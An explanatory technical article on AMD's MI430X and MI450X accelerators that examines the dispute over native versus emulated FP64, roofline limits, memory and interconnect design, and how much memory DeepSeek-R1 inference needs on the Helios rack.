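# AMD's MI430X and MI450X accelerators and the dispute over emulated FP64

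## What AMD announced and the terms needed to follow it

AMD, an American chip company, sells a family of accelerators called Instinct MI400. An accelerator is a processor that works alongside a CPU and does the heavy arithmetic. Most people still call it a GPU because it descends from graphics processors. Some buyers want accelerators for AI and others want them for scientific simulation, and the two uses need different number formats. AI models run well on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Most simulations use FP64, also called double precision, a 64-bit format that carries about 16 decimal digits.

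FP64 circuits take up chip space that could be used for AI, and both AMD and its larger rival Nvidia have cut FP64 back on their AI products. Nvidia offers software for emulated FP64, which combines many low-precision operations to produce a result of FP64 quality. Native FP64 runs on circuits built for it. Some researchers think emulation can do most of the work that native FP64 used to do. AMD's researchers disagree, at least for the great majority of scientific codes, and AMD is preparing a chip, the MI430X, with several times the native FP64 speed of Nvidia's newest accelerator.

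### The announcement of 12 November 2026

*AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) describes several announcements AMD made that day. AMD gave more detail on the MI430X, its accelerator for running simulation and AI on the same machine. It introduced the MI450X, a version of its MI455X AI accelerator with 288 GB of memory instead of 432 GB. Both go into Helios, AMD's rack system, which joins 72 accelerators. AMD also published a result from its own test of the MI455X on inference, which means running a trained AI model. The MI455X reached 21,333 tokens per second per accelerator on the model DeepSeek-R1, which AMD says is up to 30% more than Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

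The fourth item was a study by six AMD employees, *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). They measured 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks, and concluded that emulation helps only a small minority of such work. According to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), AMD's post presents the study as support for the design of the MI430X. The paper ends with a call for "continued investment in science-focused accelerators such as MI430X", so AMD has a commercial interest in its conclusions. The researchers published their test code and the exact software versions, which lets outsiders repeat the measurements, but AMD chose what to measure.

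Everything described above came out three days before the opening of SC26, the 2026 edition of a major annual supercomputing conference, though people tend to connect the announcement with the conference itself. SC26 ran from 15 to 20 November at the McCormick Place convention center in Chicago, and its exhibition was open from the 17th to the 19th.

AMD (2025) was already promoting the MI430X on 19 November 2025. At an industry meeting in Austin in May 2026, AMD (2026) projected that the chip would deliver "more than 200 TFLOPs" (trillion floating-point operations per second) of native FP64. AMD had raised that figure to 288 TFLOPS by July, when it formally launched the MI400 family, and did not change it in November. The November 2026 announcement mostly added the layout of a four-accelerator MI430X node and some projected benchmark speeds, which Peddie (2026) reports in *AMD MI430X targets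 scientific computing and AI*. Nobody outside AMD can check any of these figures yet, since the company expects the chip to be available in 2027.

### FP64, and why AI can do without it

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. FP64 spends 1 bit on the sign, 11 on the exponent and 52 on the fraction, and the value is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 1023).

The leading 1 takes up no storage, so the format has 53 significant bits, which give the 16 decimal digits of precision. The exponent covers magnitudes from about 10^−308 to 10^308.

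A weather model can need 16 digits in its intermediate steps, even though nobody measures air pressure that precisely. Suppose the pressure is 101,325.00 pascals at one grid point and 101,325.01 at the next. The difference, 0.01, drives the wind. FP32, the 32-bit format, carries about seven digits, and neighboring FP32 numbers at this magnitude are 0.0078 apart. The second pressure therefore rounds to 101,325.0078, and the difference comes out 22% too small. In FP64 the spacing is about 10^−11, so the error is negligible. A simulation makes subtractions like this at millions of points and feeds each result into the next time step.

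Solving systems of linear equations, which many simulations do constantly, can also lose digits. The condition number of the matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, indicates how much small errors in the input can grow in the answer. As a rule of thumb, a calculation loses about k digits when the condition number is 10^k. At 10^8, an FP64 calculation still has about eight digits left, and an FP32 calculation may have none. Programmers can avoid some of this loss by rearranging the calculation or correcting the answer afterwards, and not every step of every simulation needs FP64. But code that has been validated in FP64 over decades is expensive to requalify in another format.

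AI models tolerate rounding much better. A neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by trial and correction against data. No weight has a true value that it must match to ten digits. Rounding adds a little noise, which training can largely adjust for. The smallest format in common use, FP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. It is usable because blocks of 16 or 32 numbers share a scale factor. AMD says in its white paper on the MI455X's architecture that finer scaling of this kind makes it practical even to train models in FP4.

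An FP4 number takes a sixteenth of the memory and memory traffic of an FP64 number. The size of the circuit that multiplies two numbers also grows roughly with the square of their significant bits, and FP64 has 53 of these while FP4 has 2. AMD rates the MI455X at 40.3 PFLOPS (40,300 TFLOPS) in FP4 and 5 TFLOPS in FP64, a ratio of about 8,000 to 1.

In the May post, AMD also argued that AI needs FP64 indirectly, because future models will learn from the output of simulations and inherit any errors in it. That seems right, but it is only a reason for somebody to own machines that simulate accurately. The accelerator that trains the model doesn't need FP64 for this.

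### Vector units, matrix units and GEMM

Accelerators do arithmetic in two kinds of circuit, and quoted speeds often differ between them. Vector units apply one operation to many separate numbers at once, for instance adding two long lists element by element. In the MI455X, each vector unit handles 32 elements at a time and can start a new operation every clock cycle.

Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply small blocks of matrices in a single instruction. One FP64 instruction on AMD's MI355X, from the generation before the MI400, multiplies a 16×4 block by a 4×16 block. The instruction takes in 128 numbers and performs 1,024 multiply-and-add steps, so the hardware uses each number 16 times after fetching it once. This reuse lets matrix units deliver a lot of arithmetic for their size, but it also makes them of little use for calculations that aren't matrix multiplications.

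The standard operation for matrix units is GEMM, general matrix multiplication, which computes C = AB + D. Each entry of C is a sum of products along a row of A and a column of B:

c_ij = d_ij + Σ_k a_ik × b_kj.

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. In FP64, this multiplication is called DGEMM. The matrices here are dense, meaning that most entries are nonzero and the hardware has to process every entry. AI computation consists mostly of low-precision GEMMs. Simulation uses a wider mix of operations, among which Świrydowicz and colleagues list vector operations, reductions (combining a list into one number, such as its sum), stencils (updating each point of a grid from its neighbors) and sparse linear algebra, where the matrices are mostly zeros. The emulation methods that AMD's researchers tested produce DGEMM results, so they apply only to the parts of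 a program that are DGEMM or can be turned into it.

### Memory and the roofline

An accelerator's memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines how large a problem fits on the chip. Its memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units. The MI455X has 432 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s, so it can read its whole memory in about 19 milliseconds. The MI450X has a third less capacity and the same bandwidth.

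Bandwidth matters because arithmetic units can only work on data that has arrived. The roofline model puts this into one line:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Adding two lists of FP64 numbers has a very low intensity of 1/24, because each addition reads 16 bytes and writes 8. A large DGEMM has a much higher intensity. With n×n matrices, it performs 2n³ operations and moves 24n² bytes if each of the three matrices crosses the memory interface only once. Its intensity is then n/12, or about 340 for n = 4,096.

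*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) is the main argument on the other side of the dispute. Satoshi Matsuoka directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe, Japan. The paper uses the example of a seven-point stencil, which updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from itself and its six neighbors. This takes about 8 operations for every 16 bytes moved, an intensity of 0.5 operations per byte. Nvidia's B300 has a bandwidth of 8 TB/s, enough to support 8 × 0.5 = 4 TFLOPS. Its native FP64 peak is only 1.3 TFLOPS, so the stencil runs at 1.3 TFLOPS at best and leaves two thirds of the bandwidth unused.

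The ridge point is the intensity at which the limit switches from bandwidth to arithmetic, and it equals peak rate divided by bandwidth. Programs below it are bandwidth-bound, so faster arithmetic would not help them, and programs above it are compute-bound. Matsuoka puts the B300's ridge point at 0.16 operations per byte. Świrydowicz and colleagues get 0.21 for the MI455X and 1.5 for Nvidia's Rubin. The same division gives about 10 for the MI355X and about 12 for the MI430X.

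Whether a program is bandwidth-bound depends on the chip as well as the program. The stencil is bandwidth-bound on an MI355X but compute-bound on a B300, even though the two have equal bandwidth. These numbers somewhat weaken the common argument that FP64 speed hardly matters because simulations are mostly bandwidth-bound.

The formula limits the stencil to 11 TFLOPS on Rubin, which has 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and an FP64 peak of 33 TFLOPS, and to 11.65 TFLOPS on the MI430X, which has 23.3 TB/s and 288 TFLOPS. The MI430X's FP64 peak is almost nine times as high, but its ceiling on this calculation is only 6% higher, all because of its slightly faster memory. At an intensity of 10, the ceilings are 33 TFLOPS for Rubin and 233 for the MI430X. A peak FP64 figure therefore means little until one knows the intensity of the code. Real programs fall short of these ceilings for reasons the roofline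 leaves out, such as waiting for other chips.

### Native FP64, chip by chip

The table gives peak rates and the type of unit each applies to, which matters because both vendors and critics compare figures for different types. The MI355X figures come from AMD's specifications as listed by the hardware news site Wccftech. The MI430X figure is AMD's projection, and AMD specifies in its footnotes that it refers to vector FP64. The H100 row is for the SXM, the faster version of that chip.

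| Chip | Native FP64, TFLOPS | Type of unit | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 34 / 67 | vector / matrix | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B200 | about 40 | matrix | Matsuoka |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1.3 | matrix | Matsuoka |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 33 | vector | Matsuoka |
| AMD MI300A | 61.3 / 122.6 | vector / matrix | AMD |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 / 78.6 | vector / matrix | Wccftech |
| AMD MI455X | 5 / 5 | vector / matrix | AMD |
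| AMD MI430X | 288 (projected) | vector | AMD |

Most of the dispute stems from the changes shown in the Nvidia rows. Matsuoka calls the H100 the last balanced GPU for high-performance computing, and the FP64 matrix rate fell by a factor of about 50 between the H100 and the B300. Rubin restores much of the speed. Matsuoka still describes it as a further step down from the B200, but he is comparing a vector rate with a matrix rate, and Rubin's vector rate is about the same as the H100's.

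AMD has also cut FP64 performance on some chips. It halved the FP64 matrix rate between the MI300X, a close relative of the MI300A, and the MI355X, and its MI455X has less native FP64 than Rubin. AMD has split its range between the MI455X for AI, which has very little FP64, and the MI430X for science, which has a lot. The trade-off is that the MI430X is slower at AI, peaking at 9.2 PFLOPS in FP4, less than a quarter of the MI455X's rate.

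Nvidia uses emulation to speed up FP64 matrix multiplication (DGEMM). For Rubin, it lists 33 TFLOPS of native FP64 and about 200 TFLOPS of emulated DGEMM. AMD advertises the MI430X as up to 8.7 times as fast as Rubin in FP64, based on vector rates of 288 and 33 TFLOPS. If emulated results count as equivalent and the MI430X multiplies matrices at its vector rate, it is about 1.4 times as fast as Rubin in dense matrix multiplication (288 against 200 TFLOPS). Emulation doesn't speed up the rest of a program's FP64 arithmetic unless that arithmetic can be recast as matrix multiplication, which Matsuoka argues is possible for many kinds of code.

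## The MI430X: specifications and projected performance

AMD's product page lists the MI430X at 288 TFLOPS in FP64 and 9.2 PFLOPS in FP4. Both figures are theoretical peaks. The chip has 256 workgroup processors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. It also has 432 GB of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. AMD gives the memory bandwidth as 23.3 TB/s, though the same page later says 2.3 TB/s, which must be a typing error.

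### What a theoretical peak is

A theoretical peak comes from a multiplication, and nobody has to run a program to get it:

peak = number of units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency.

For the MI455X, all three factors are public. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) puts one workgroup processor at 512 FP32 operations per cycle. Multiplying that by 256 processors and a 2.4 GHz clock gives 315 TFLOPS, the FP32 rate AMD quotes.

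The formula assumes that every unit starts new work on every cycle, at the highest clock frequency, with its data already available. It also assumes that every instruction is a fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c in one step and counts as two operations. A program that only adds numbers can reach at most half the peak, or 144 TFLOPS on the MI430X. Chips also tend to lower their clock frequency under heavy load to stay within their power limit.

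AMD's product page for the MI430X gives neither a clock frequency nor a power limit, but the two published peaks suggest that the clock is probably about 2.2 GHz. At that frequency, the chip would reach 288 TFLOPS in FP64 and 9.2 PFLOPS in FP4 if each workgroup processor does 512 FP64 operations or 16,384 FP4 operations per cycle. The estimate is plausible because hardware counts of this kind are normally powers of two and both peaks fit the same frequency.

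If it is, an MI430X workgroup processor does as many FP64 operations per cycle as an MI455X workgroup processor does FP32 operations. The MI455X processor reaches 512 FP32 operations per cycle because each of its four 32-wide vector units can start two instructions at once. AMD may have done the same for FP64 in the MI430X. In that case, a program would need a steady supply of paired, independent multiply-adds to get near 288 TFLOPS, and many simulation codes would not have one.

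### Vector or matrix

The 288 TFLOPS figure is a vector rate. Neither the product page nor AMD's page for the MI400 family lists an FP64 matrix figure.

Vector speed is the relevant figure for AMD's argument, because ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks in the study by Świrydowicz and colleagues depend mainly on native vector FP64. But a buyer whose code consists largely of dense matrix multiplication needs to know the matrix speed, and the ratio between the two differs among AMD's earlier chips. The MI300A's matrix units are twice as fast in FP64 as its vector units, while the MI355X has the same rate for both. The MI430X could therefore multiply matrices at 288 TFLOPS, at 576, or at some other rate. At 288, it would be 1.4 times as fast as Rubin's emulated DGEMM, and at 576, 2.9 times as fast.

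### How the figures changed

In November 2025, AMD said the MI430X would have 432 GB of memory, 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth and hardware FP64, but gave no FP64 speed. It first gave one in a May 2026 preview, projecting more than 200 TFLOPS, which it said was over six times Rubin's FP64 performance. *Back to basics*, a report on that preview by the German technology news site heise, still listed the bandwidth as 19.6 TB/s.

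TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* pointed out that the 288 TFLOPS AMD (2026) gave at the July launch was the only performance figure in the press release for the whole family. AMD's product pages now list a bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s, and ServerNews reported the same memory figures from AMD's November statement.

The increase in bandwidth probably comes from running the memory about 19% faster. Each HBM4 stack has a connection 2,048 bits wide, so the MI455X's 12 stacks can transfer 24,576 bits at once. heise presumes that the MI430X also has 12 stacks. With that many, the total bandwidth is 19.7 TB/s if each line carries 6.4 billion bits per second, and 23.3 TB/s if each carries 7.6 billion.

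The change in the FP64 figure is harder to explain. The 288 AMD published in July is consistent with the "more than 200" it gave less than three months earlier, but is 44% above that lower bound. AMD may have been cautious in May, or it may have settled the clock and the design of the units by July. In its footnotes, AMD describes the July figure as an engineering projection too, and warns that results may change when the product comes out.

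### Compared with Rubin and AMD's own AI chips

AMD's product page compares one MI430X with one Nvidia Rubin GPU. AMD labels the Rubin GPU "Vera Rubin", which is Nvidia's name for the combination of its Vera CPU and Rubin GPU. The FP4 rates below for Rubin and the MI355X come from StorageReview, a site that covers data center hardware.

| | MI430X | MI455X | Nvidia Rubin | MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
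| FP64 vector, TFLOPS | 288 | 5 | 33 | 78.6 |
| FP4, PFLOPS | 9.2 | 40.3 | 35 | 10.1 |
| Memory, GB | 432 | 432 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 23.3 | 23.3 | 22 | 8 |

AMD advertises 8.7 times Rubin's FP64 speed, 50% more memory and 6% more bandwidth. The extra memory lets a GPU hold a larger piece of a simulation. If a code stores 20 FP64 values (160 bytes) at each grid point, the MI430X could hold 2.7 billion points, a cube of about 1,390 points on each side. Rubin could hold 1.8 billion, a cube of about 1,220 points on each side. In three dimensions, 50% more memory therefore allows only 14% finer resolution. The extra memory can also reduce the number of GPUs that a simulation needs and the traffic between them. Peddie suggests that software vendors test whether their applications benefit in this way.

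Nvidia has a clear lead in AI arithmetic. Rubin's peak FP4 rate is 3.8 times the MI430X's, though AMD and Nvidia scale their FP4 numbers differently, and StorageReview advises treating such rates as advertised peaks.

Comparing the MI430X with the MI455X shows more directly what AMD gave up for FP64, because the two chips have the same architecture, memory capacity and bandwidth. The MI430X has 283 TFLOPS more FP64 and 31 PFLOPS less FP4, so AMD gave up about 110 FP4 operations for each additional FP64 operation. This ratio doesn't translate directly into chip area, because the compute dies may differ in size and the chips may run at different clock frequencies and power levels.

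The trade-off looks smaller when the MI430X is compared with the previous generation. It is about 9% slower than the MI355X in FP4 but has 3.7 times the FP64 vector rate and 2.9 times the bandwidth. The MI355X's 10.1 PFLOPS in FP4 works out to 16,384 operations per cycle for each of its 256 compute units at 2.4 GHz, the same count inferred above for the MI430X. AMD seems to have kept FP4 throughput per unit the same and used the new generation's gains for FP64 and memory.

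On some AI tasks, the MI430X will be less than 4.4 times slower than the MI455X. When a language model generates text for a few users at a time, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token and does little arithmetic with each weight. Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this work, and the two chips have the same bandwidth. Training, and inference for many users at once, depend much more on the FP4 and FP8 rates.

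### CDNA 5 and the chiplets

Both chips use CDNA 5, the fifth generation of AMD's architecture for data center GPUs. AMD has confirmed little about the MI430X beyond the headline specifications and the use of Wave32. A wave is a group of threads that carry out the same instruction together, each on its own data. CDNA 5 uses waves of 32 threads, while earlier CDNA chips used waves of 64.

The change can help simulation codes with many conditional branches. If a program treats wet grid cells differently from dry ones and a wave of threads covers both kinds, the hardware has to run the two branches one after the other, with some threads idle each time. Smaller waves are less likely to cover both kinds. But programmers who hard-coded a wave size of 64 for the MI250X or MI300A will have to change their code.

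Everything else that AMD has published about the construction of CDNA 5 concerns the MI455X. According to AMD's white paper, that chip is an assembly of smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets or dies. Eight compute dies each hold 32 active workgroup processors. Cozma and colleagues add that each die has 34 and that AMD disables two, a common way to use dies with small defects. Two more dies hold a shared cache and the connections between the parts, and another two handle input and output. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the compute dies in its 2-nanometer process and the cache dies in a 3-nanometer one. The package has 320 billion transistors.

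The MI455X's shared cache holds 192 MB, six times as much as the MI355X's, and delivers up to 54 TB/s, more than twice the bandwidth of the HBM4. Such a cache would help simulations, because a stencil code reads each grid value several times while updating neighboring points, and values still in the cache don't have to be fetched from memory again. The MI455X's CDNA 5 architecture also has multicast loads, in which one cache read supplies several workgroup processors at once. These mainly speed up matrix multiplication, where many processors need the same block of a matrix. AMD hasn't said how many dies the MI430X has or whether it has the same cache.

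The MI430X almost certainly has different compute dies from the MI455X. heise wrote in May that AMD must produce separate dies for the MI430X, with arithmetic units and data paths designed for 64-bit values and with fewer AI units. The published FP64 rates support this, since a change of settings cannot raise the MI455X's 5 TFLOPS to the MI430X's 288. Chiplets let a company replace the compute dies and keep the rest of the package. The identical memory capacity, bandwidth and number of workgroup processors suggest but don't prove that AMD did this.

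### The four-GPU node

Each supercomputer node, or server, in the design AMD presented in November pairs one sixth-generation EPYC server CPU with four MI430X accelerators. According to Peddie, AMD's Infinity Fabric links each GPU to the other three without a switch. Each GPU can send up to 384 GB/s while receiving at the same rate, for a total of 12.3 terabits per second in each direction across all four.

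If a GPU's bandwidth divides evenly among its three neighbors, each pair of GPUs has 128 GB/s in each direction. That is far below the 23.3 TB/s at which a GPU reads its own memory, so the arrangement suits programs that compute a lot between exchanges and send relatively little data. Peddie names three communication patterns it serves.

The first is the halo exchange. A simulation usually cuts its grid into blocks and gives one to each GPU. To update the points at the edge of its block, a GPU needs the values just across the boundary, so neighbors swap a thin layer of points, called the halo, at each time step. A block of 2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 points with one FP64 value each takes up 64 GB, and one face takes up 32 MB. Sending the face at 128 GB/s takes 0.25 milliseconds. Reading the block once from memory takes 2.7 milliseconds, and a real code also writes the results back. The GPU can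 often send the halo while it computes the interior, which hides most of the delay.

The second pattern is reductions. To find the total energy in a simulation, for instance, each GPU adds up its own part, and the GPUs then combine the four results. The messages are a few bytes long, so latency, the delay before a message arrives, matters far more than bandwidth. The same is true of small-message collectives, in which every GPU exchanges a little data with all the others. Iterative solvers for linear equations can perform thousands of reductions in a run. A direct link has fewer components in the path than a switched one, which should reduce latency, although Peddie gives no latency figures from AMD.

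Helios, the rack for the MI455X, connects its 72 GPUs through 12 switches rather than a direct mesh. Each GPU is connected to every switch, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. A direct mesh needs n(n − 1)/2 connections for n GPUs, which is 6 for four GPUs but 2,556 for 72, and each of the 72 GPUs would need 71 links. AMD gives the bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s per GPU, which counts both directions. The bandwidth in one direction is 1.8 TB/s, or 4.7 times the MI430X's comparable 384 GB/s.

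The gap widens for traffic between just two GPUs. Through the switches, an MI455X can use its full 1.8 TB/s to communicate with one other GPU, 14 times the 128 GB/s of a direct link in the mesh. AMD's white paper lists this flexibility as one reason for using switches. Large AI models need it because they run across dozens of GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. Some scientific codes move data in a similar way, notably those that rely on large three-dimensional Fourier transforms, where every GPU must send part of its data to every other. On MI430X systems, such a code would use the supercomputer's general network if it needed more than four GPUs.

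Peddie notes that a mesh without switches can simplify the node, with effects on power, cooling and maintenance, but that its economics depend on the implementation.

AMD also says that developers who know the MI300A can carry over their experience with shared memory. However, the MI300A has CPU and GPU cores in a single package, and both work directly on the same memory. In the new node the CPU is a separate chip, so data passing between the CPU and GPU has to cross a link. For the MI455X, AMD rates this link at 256 GB/s, counting both directions, and says the CPU can read GPU memory through it without separate copies. Nvidia's Vera CPU has a much faster connection, which StorageReview puts at 1.8 TB/s for two Rubin GPUs. The link speed could strongly affect codes that still run partly on the CPU, but AMD doesn't list it on the MI430X's product page.

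### Projected gains over the MI300A

In November AMD projected that the MI430X would run four scientific computing benchmarks between 3.96 and 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A, the chip in the El Capitan supercomputer. The benchmarks cover dense numerical computation, memory bandwidth, mixed-precision processing and communication. Peddie reports that the MI300A results are measurements, while those for the MI430X come from engineering models and preliminary targets for the silicon.

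The dense benchmark is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which is used to rank the world's supercomputers. It solves a large system of linear equations in FP64, mostly by multiplying matrices. AMD projects that the chip will reach 190 TFLOPS on HPL, about 66% of its stated FP64 peak. The gap is plausible because parts of the calculation can't keep all the chip's units busy. An exaflop (a million TFLOPS) would take 3,500 GPUs at the peak rate but almost 5,300 at the projected HPL rate, before any losses from communication across the machine.

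If AMD is comparing single chips, the range of gains implies that the MI300A reached 34 to 48 TFLOPS in HPL, which is 56 to 78% of its vector peak but only 28 to 39% of its matrix peak. The HPL projection therefore doesn't establish the MI430X's matrix rate either. If that rate were 576 TFLOPS, the projected 190 TFLOPS would be 33% of it, within the MI300A's range.

BabelStream measures memory bandwidth by copying, scaling and adding long lists of numbers, which takes so little arithmetic that memory limits the speed. AMD projects that the MI430X will reach 20 TB/s on it, or about 86% of the specified bandwidth. At that rate, the seven-point stencil, with an intensity of 0.5 FLOPs per byte, would run at no more than 10 TFLOPS, or 3.5% of the FP64 peak. The MI430X's small bandwidth advantage over Rubin is also uncertain, because Rubin would match 20 TB/s if it sustained 91% of its specified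 22 TB/s.

A mixed-precision program does most of its work in shorter number formats and uses FP64 where accuracy requires it. The gain on such a test depends on how much of the work runs in each format, so it is a poor measure of native FP64 performance on its own. In the communication benchmark, the result depends on both the chip and the links between processors.

The projected gains are about as large as the specifications suggest. The MI430X has 4.7 times the MI300A's peak vector FP64 throughput and 4.4 times its memory bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s. The projections are therefore believable, but they add little independent evidence because AMD's models presumably start from the same specifications. The comparison also sets projected results for the MI430X against measured results for the MI300A. Measurements include any losses from power limits, immature compilers and badly tuned libraries,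 while projections include only the losses that AMD's engineers anticipated. Any loss they missed would make the projected gains too high.

The projected gains also depend on the baseline. The MI300A is the natural baseline for a laboratory replacing a machine like El Capitan, and AMD presents the MI430X as the MI300A's successor. The MI355X is newer and has higher peak FP64 vector performance and bandwidth, so the gains over it would probably be smaller.

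HPL and BabelStream also don't test the kind of work AMD recommends the chip for. HPL depends mainly on matrix multiplication, which emulation can handle, and BabelStream would run almost as fast with far fewer FP64 units. A code with high arithmetic intensity and little matrix multiplication would test the 288 TFLOPS figure much more directly.

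## The MI450X: less memory, and the test behind AMD's speed claim

AMD could only project the MI430X's speed, but in November it published a measurement for AI work. AMD tested the MI455X, not the new MI450X. The MI450X has a third less memory than the MI455X, which can affect how fast it runs a large AI model.

### The chip and its reused name

The MI450X has less memory than the MI455X but the same stated compute, bandwidth and network links. Peddie calls its FP64 "token". If the compute is identical, the FP64 peak is 5 TFLOPS, less than a fifteenth of the MI355X's, and the chip is of little use for simulation codes.

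Earlier reports used the name MI450X for a different chip. TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* listed AMD's "MI450 series" racks with 1.5 times the memory of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which fits a 432 GB chip. It also repeated a rumor that the "MI450X" had led Nvidia to raise Rubin's power limit. AMD (2025) called the chip with twelve memory stacks the MI455X. According to Tom's Hardware, the family AMD showed at the CES trade show in January 2026 consisted of the MI430X, MI440X and MI455X. By July, Digital Citizen's *AMD Instinct MI455X Brings 432GB of HBM4 and 40 PFLOPs* mentioned an MI450X alongside the MI455X. An older article about an MI450X with 432 GB is almost certainly about today's MI455X.

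| | MI450X | MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, GB | 288 | 432 | 288 |
| HBM4 stacks | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 23.3 | 23.3 | 22 |
| Bandwidth per stack, TB/s | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.75 |
| FP4, PFLOPS | 40.3 | 40.3 | 35 |
| Memory in a rack of 72, TB | 20.7 | 31.1 | 20.7 |

### The same bandwidth from fewer stacks

Each stack holds 36 GB in both AMD chips, so AMD reduced the memory by removing four stacks. Removing stacks normally reduces bandwidth too, because a GPU reads from all its stacks at once and their speeds add up. Eight stacks running at the MI455X's speed would deliver 15.5 TB/s. To reach 23.3 TB/s, each stack has to deliver 2.9 TB/s instead of 1.9. With 2,048 data lines per stack, each line has to carry 11.4 billion bits per second, compared with 7.6 billion in the MI455X.

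Such speeds are feasible. Rubin's eight stacks already need 10.7 billion bits per second per line, so the MI450X needs memory only about 6% faster than Rubin's. But neither Peddie nor ServerNews reports an explanation from AMD for the higher speed. Most likely, AMD will buy a faster grade of HBM4 for the MI450X. Putting the faster memory in the smaller product would be odd, though. Twelve stacks at that speed would give the MI455X about 35 TB/s, and AMD doesn't offer such a version. Perhaps the rest of the chip can't handle more than 23.3 TB/s, or AMD can't get enough of the faster stacks. Until AMD publishes the memory speed, the MI450X's bandwidth figure is less certain than the MI455X's.

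### The Helios rack

StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* explains that AMD has published Helios, the rack for both chips, as a reference design that large cloud companies can adapt to their own buildings and networks. The reference version has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one EPYC CPU. The compute trays sit in two banks of nine, with six switch trays between them, each containing two Broadcom Ethernet switch chips. The rack is 1.2 meters wide and draws 225 to 245 kW, or a little over 3 kW per GPU including the power used by the rest of the rack. About 385 liters of coolant flow through it every minute.

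Each GPU has 36 links inside the rack, three to each of the 12 switch chips. If one switch chip fails, every GPU loses a twelfth of its bandwidth to the others, and the work continues after a short pause. If a whole switch tray fails, every GPU loses a sixth. Vera Rubin racks spread the same traffic over nine switch trays, so a failed tray removes about a ninth of the bandwidth, but they need 36 switch chips instead of 12. Each Helios GPU has three 800-gigabit network cards for traffic that leaves the rack. Together they carry 300 GB/s in each direction, a sixth of what the GPU can send to others in the same rack.

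The links inside the rack carry ordinary memory reads and writes, so any GPU can use the memory of the other 71. But a GPU reads its own memory about 13 times as fast as it receives data from the rest of the rack, so software has to place data carefully.

With the MI455X, the pool holds 31 TB and has a combined bandwidth of 1.7 PB/s, according to the figures AMD (2026) gave at the July launch. AMD emphasized that it had 50% more memory than Vera Rubin. A rack of 72 MI450X accelerators does not have this advantage, since it holds 20.7 TB, the same as Nvidia's.

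### What fills the memory

During inference, most of the memory goes to two things. One is the model's weights, which take up

number of weights × bits per weight / 8

bytes. This amount stays the same however many people use the model.

The other is the key-value cache. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, each layer of the model compares the current position with every earlier one in the conversation. The software keeps two intermediate results, the key and the value, for each earlier token, because recomputing them at every step would be far too slow. The cache takes up

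conversations × tokens per conversation × bytes per token.

It grows with the length of conversations and the number of users. AI agents add to the load because they carry a growing history from one step to the next, which NVIDIA (2026) gives as one reason they demand more from inference systems.

DeepSeek-R1, the model in AMD's test, has 671 billion weights, according to The Tech Revolutionist (2025). At 4 bits each, they take about 336 GB, which fits in one MI455X but not in one MI450X. FP4 also needs scale factors. With one 8-bit factor for every 32 weights, the total is 356 GB, which leaves 76 GB free on the MI455X.

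DeepSeek-R1 also has an unusually compact cache. The model has 61 layers and stores 576 numbers per layer for each token, which takes about 70 kB in a 16-bit format. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model released in 2024, needs about 516 kB per token. The 76 GB left on the MI455X would hold roughly 1.1 million DeepSeek-R1 tokens, enough for a hundred conversations of almost 11,000 tokens each. At Llama's 516 kB per token, the same space would hold about 14 such conversations.

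### Why a rack softens the limit

Few operators would run DeepSeek-R1 on a single accelerator. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the weights belong to small sub-networks called experts, and only a few experts are used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek developed R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). The other weights must stay in memory because the next token may use them, but they can be on other GPUs.

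Nvidia calls its version of this method Wide Expert Parallel. According to The Decoder, it spreads the experts over more GPUs so that no single GPU becomes a bottleneck. At each layer with experts, a GPU sends its intermediate results to the GPUs that hold the selected experts, which do the computation and send the results back. This happens dozens of times for every token, so the method depends on fast links inside the rack.

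If 72 GPUs share the weights evenly, each holds about 5 GB of them, and the rest of the memory is free for the cache. (In practice, operators copy some weights to every GPU, which raises the figure somewhat.) The number of GPUs that share one copy of the model largely determines how much the missing memory hurts:

| GPUs sharing one copy of DeepSeek-R1 | Left for cache, MI450X | Left for cache, MI455X | MI455X advantage |
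|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not fit | 76 GB | – |
| 2 | 220 GB | 508 GB | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 796 GB | 1,372 GB | 1.7 times |
| 72 | 20.4 TB | 30.7 TB | 1.5 times |

The four-GPU row corresponds to one Helios compute tray. StorageReview describes a feature, Virtual Pods, that lets an operator isolate one or more trays for a single customer, so groups of this size could be common.

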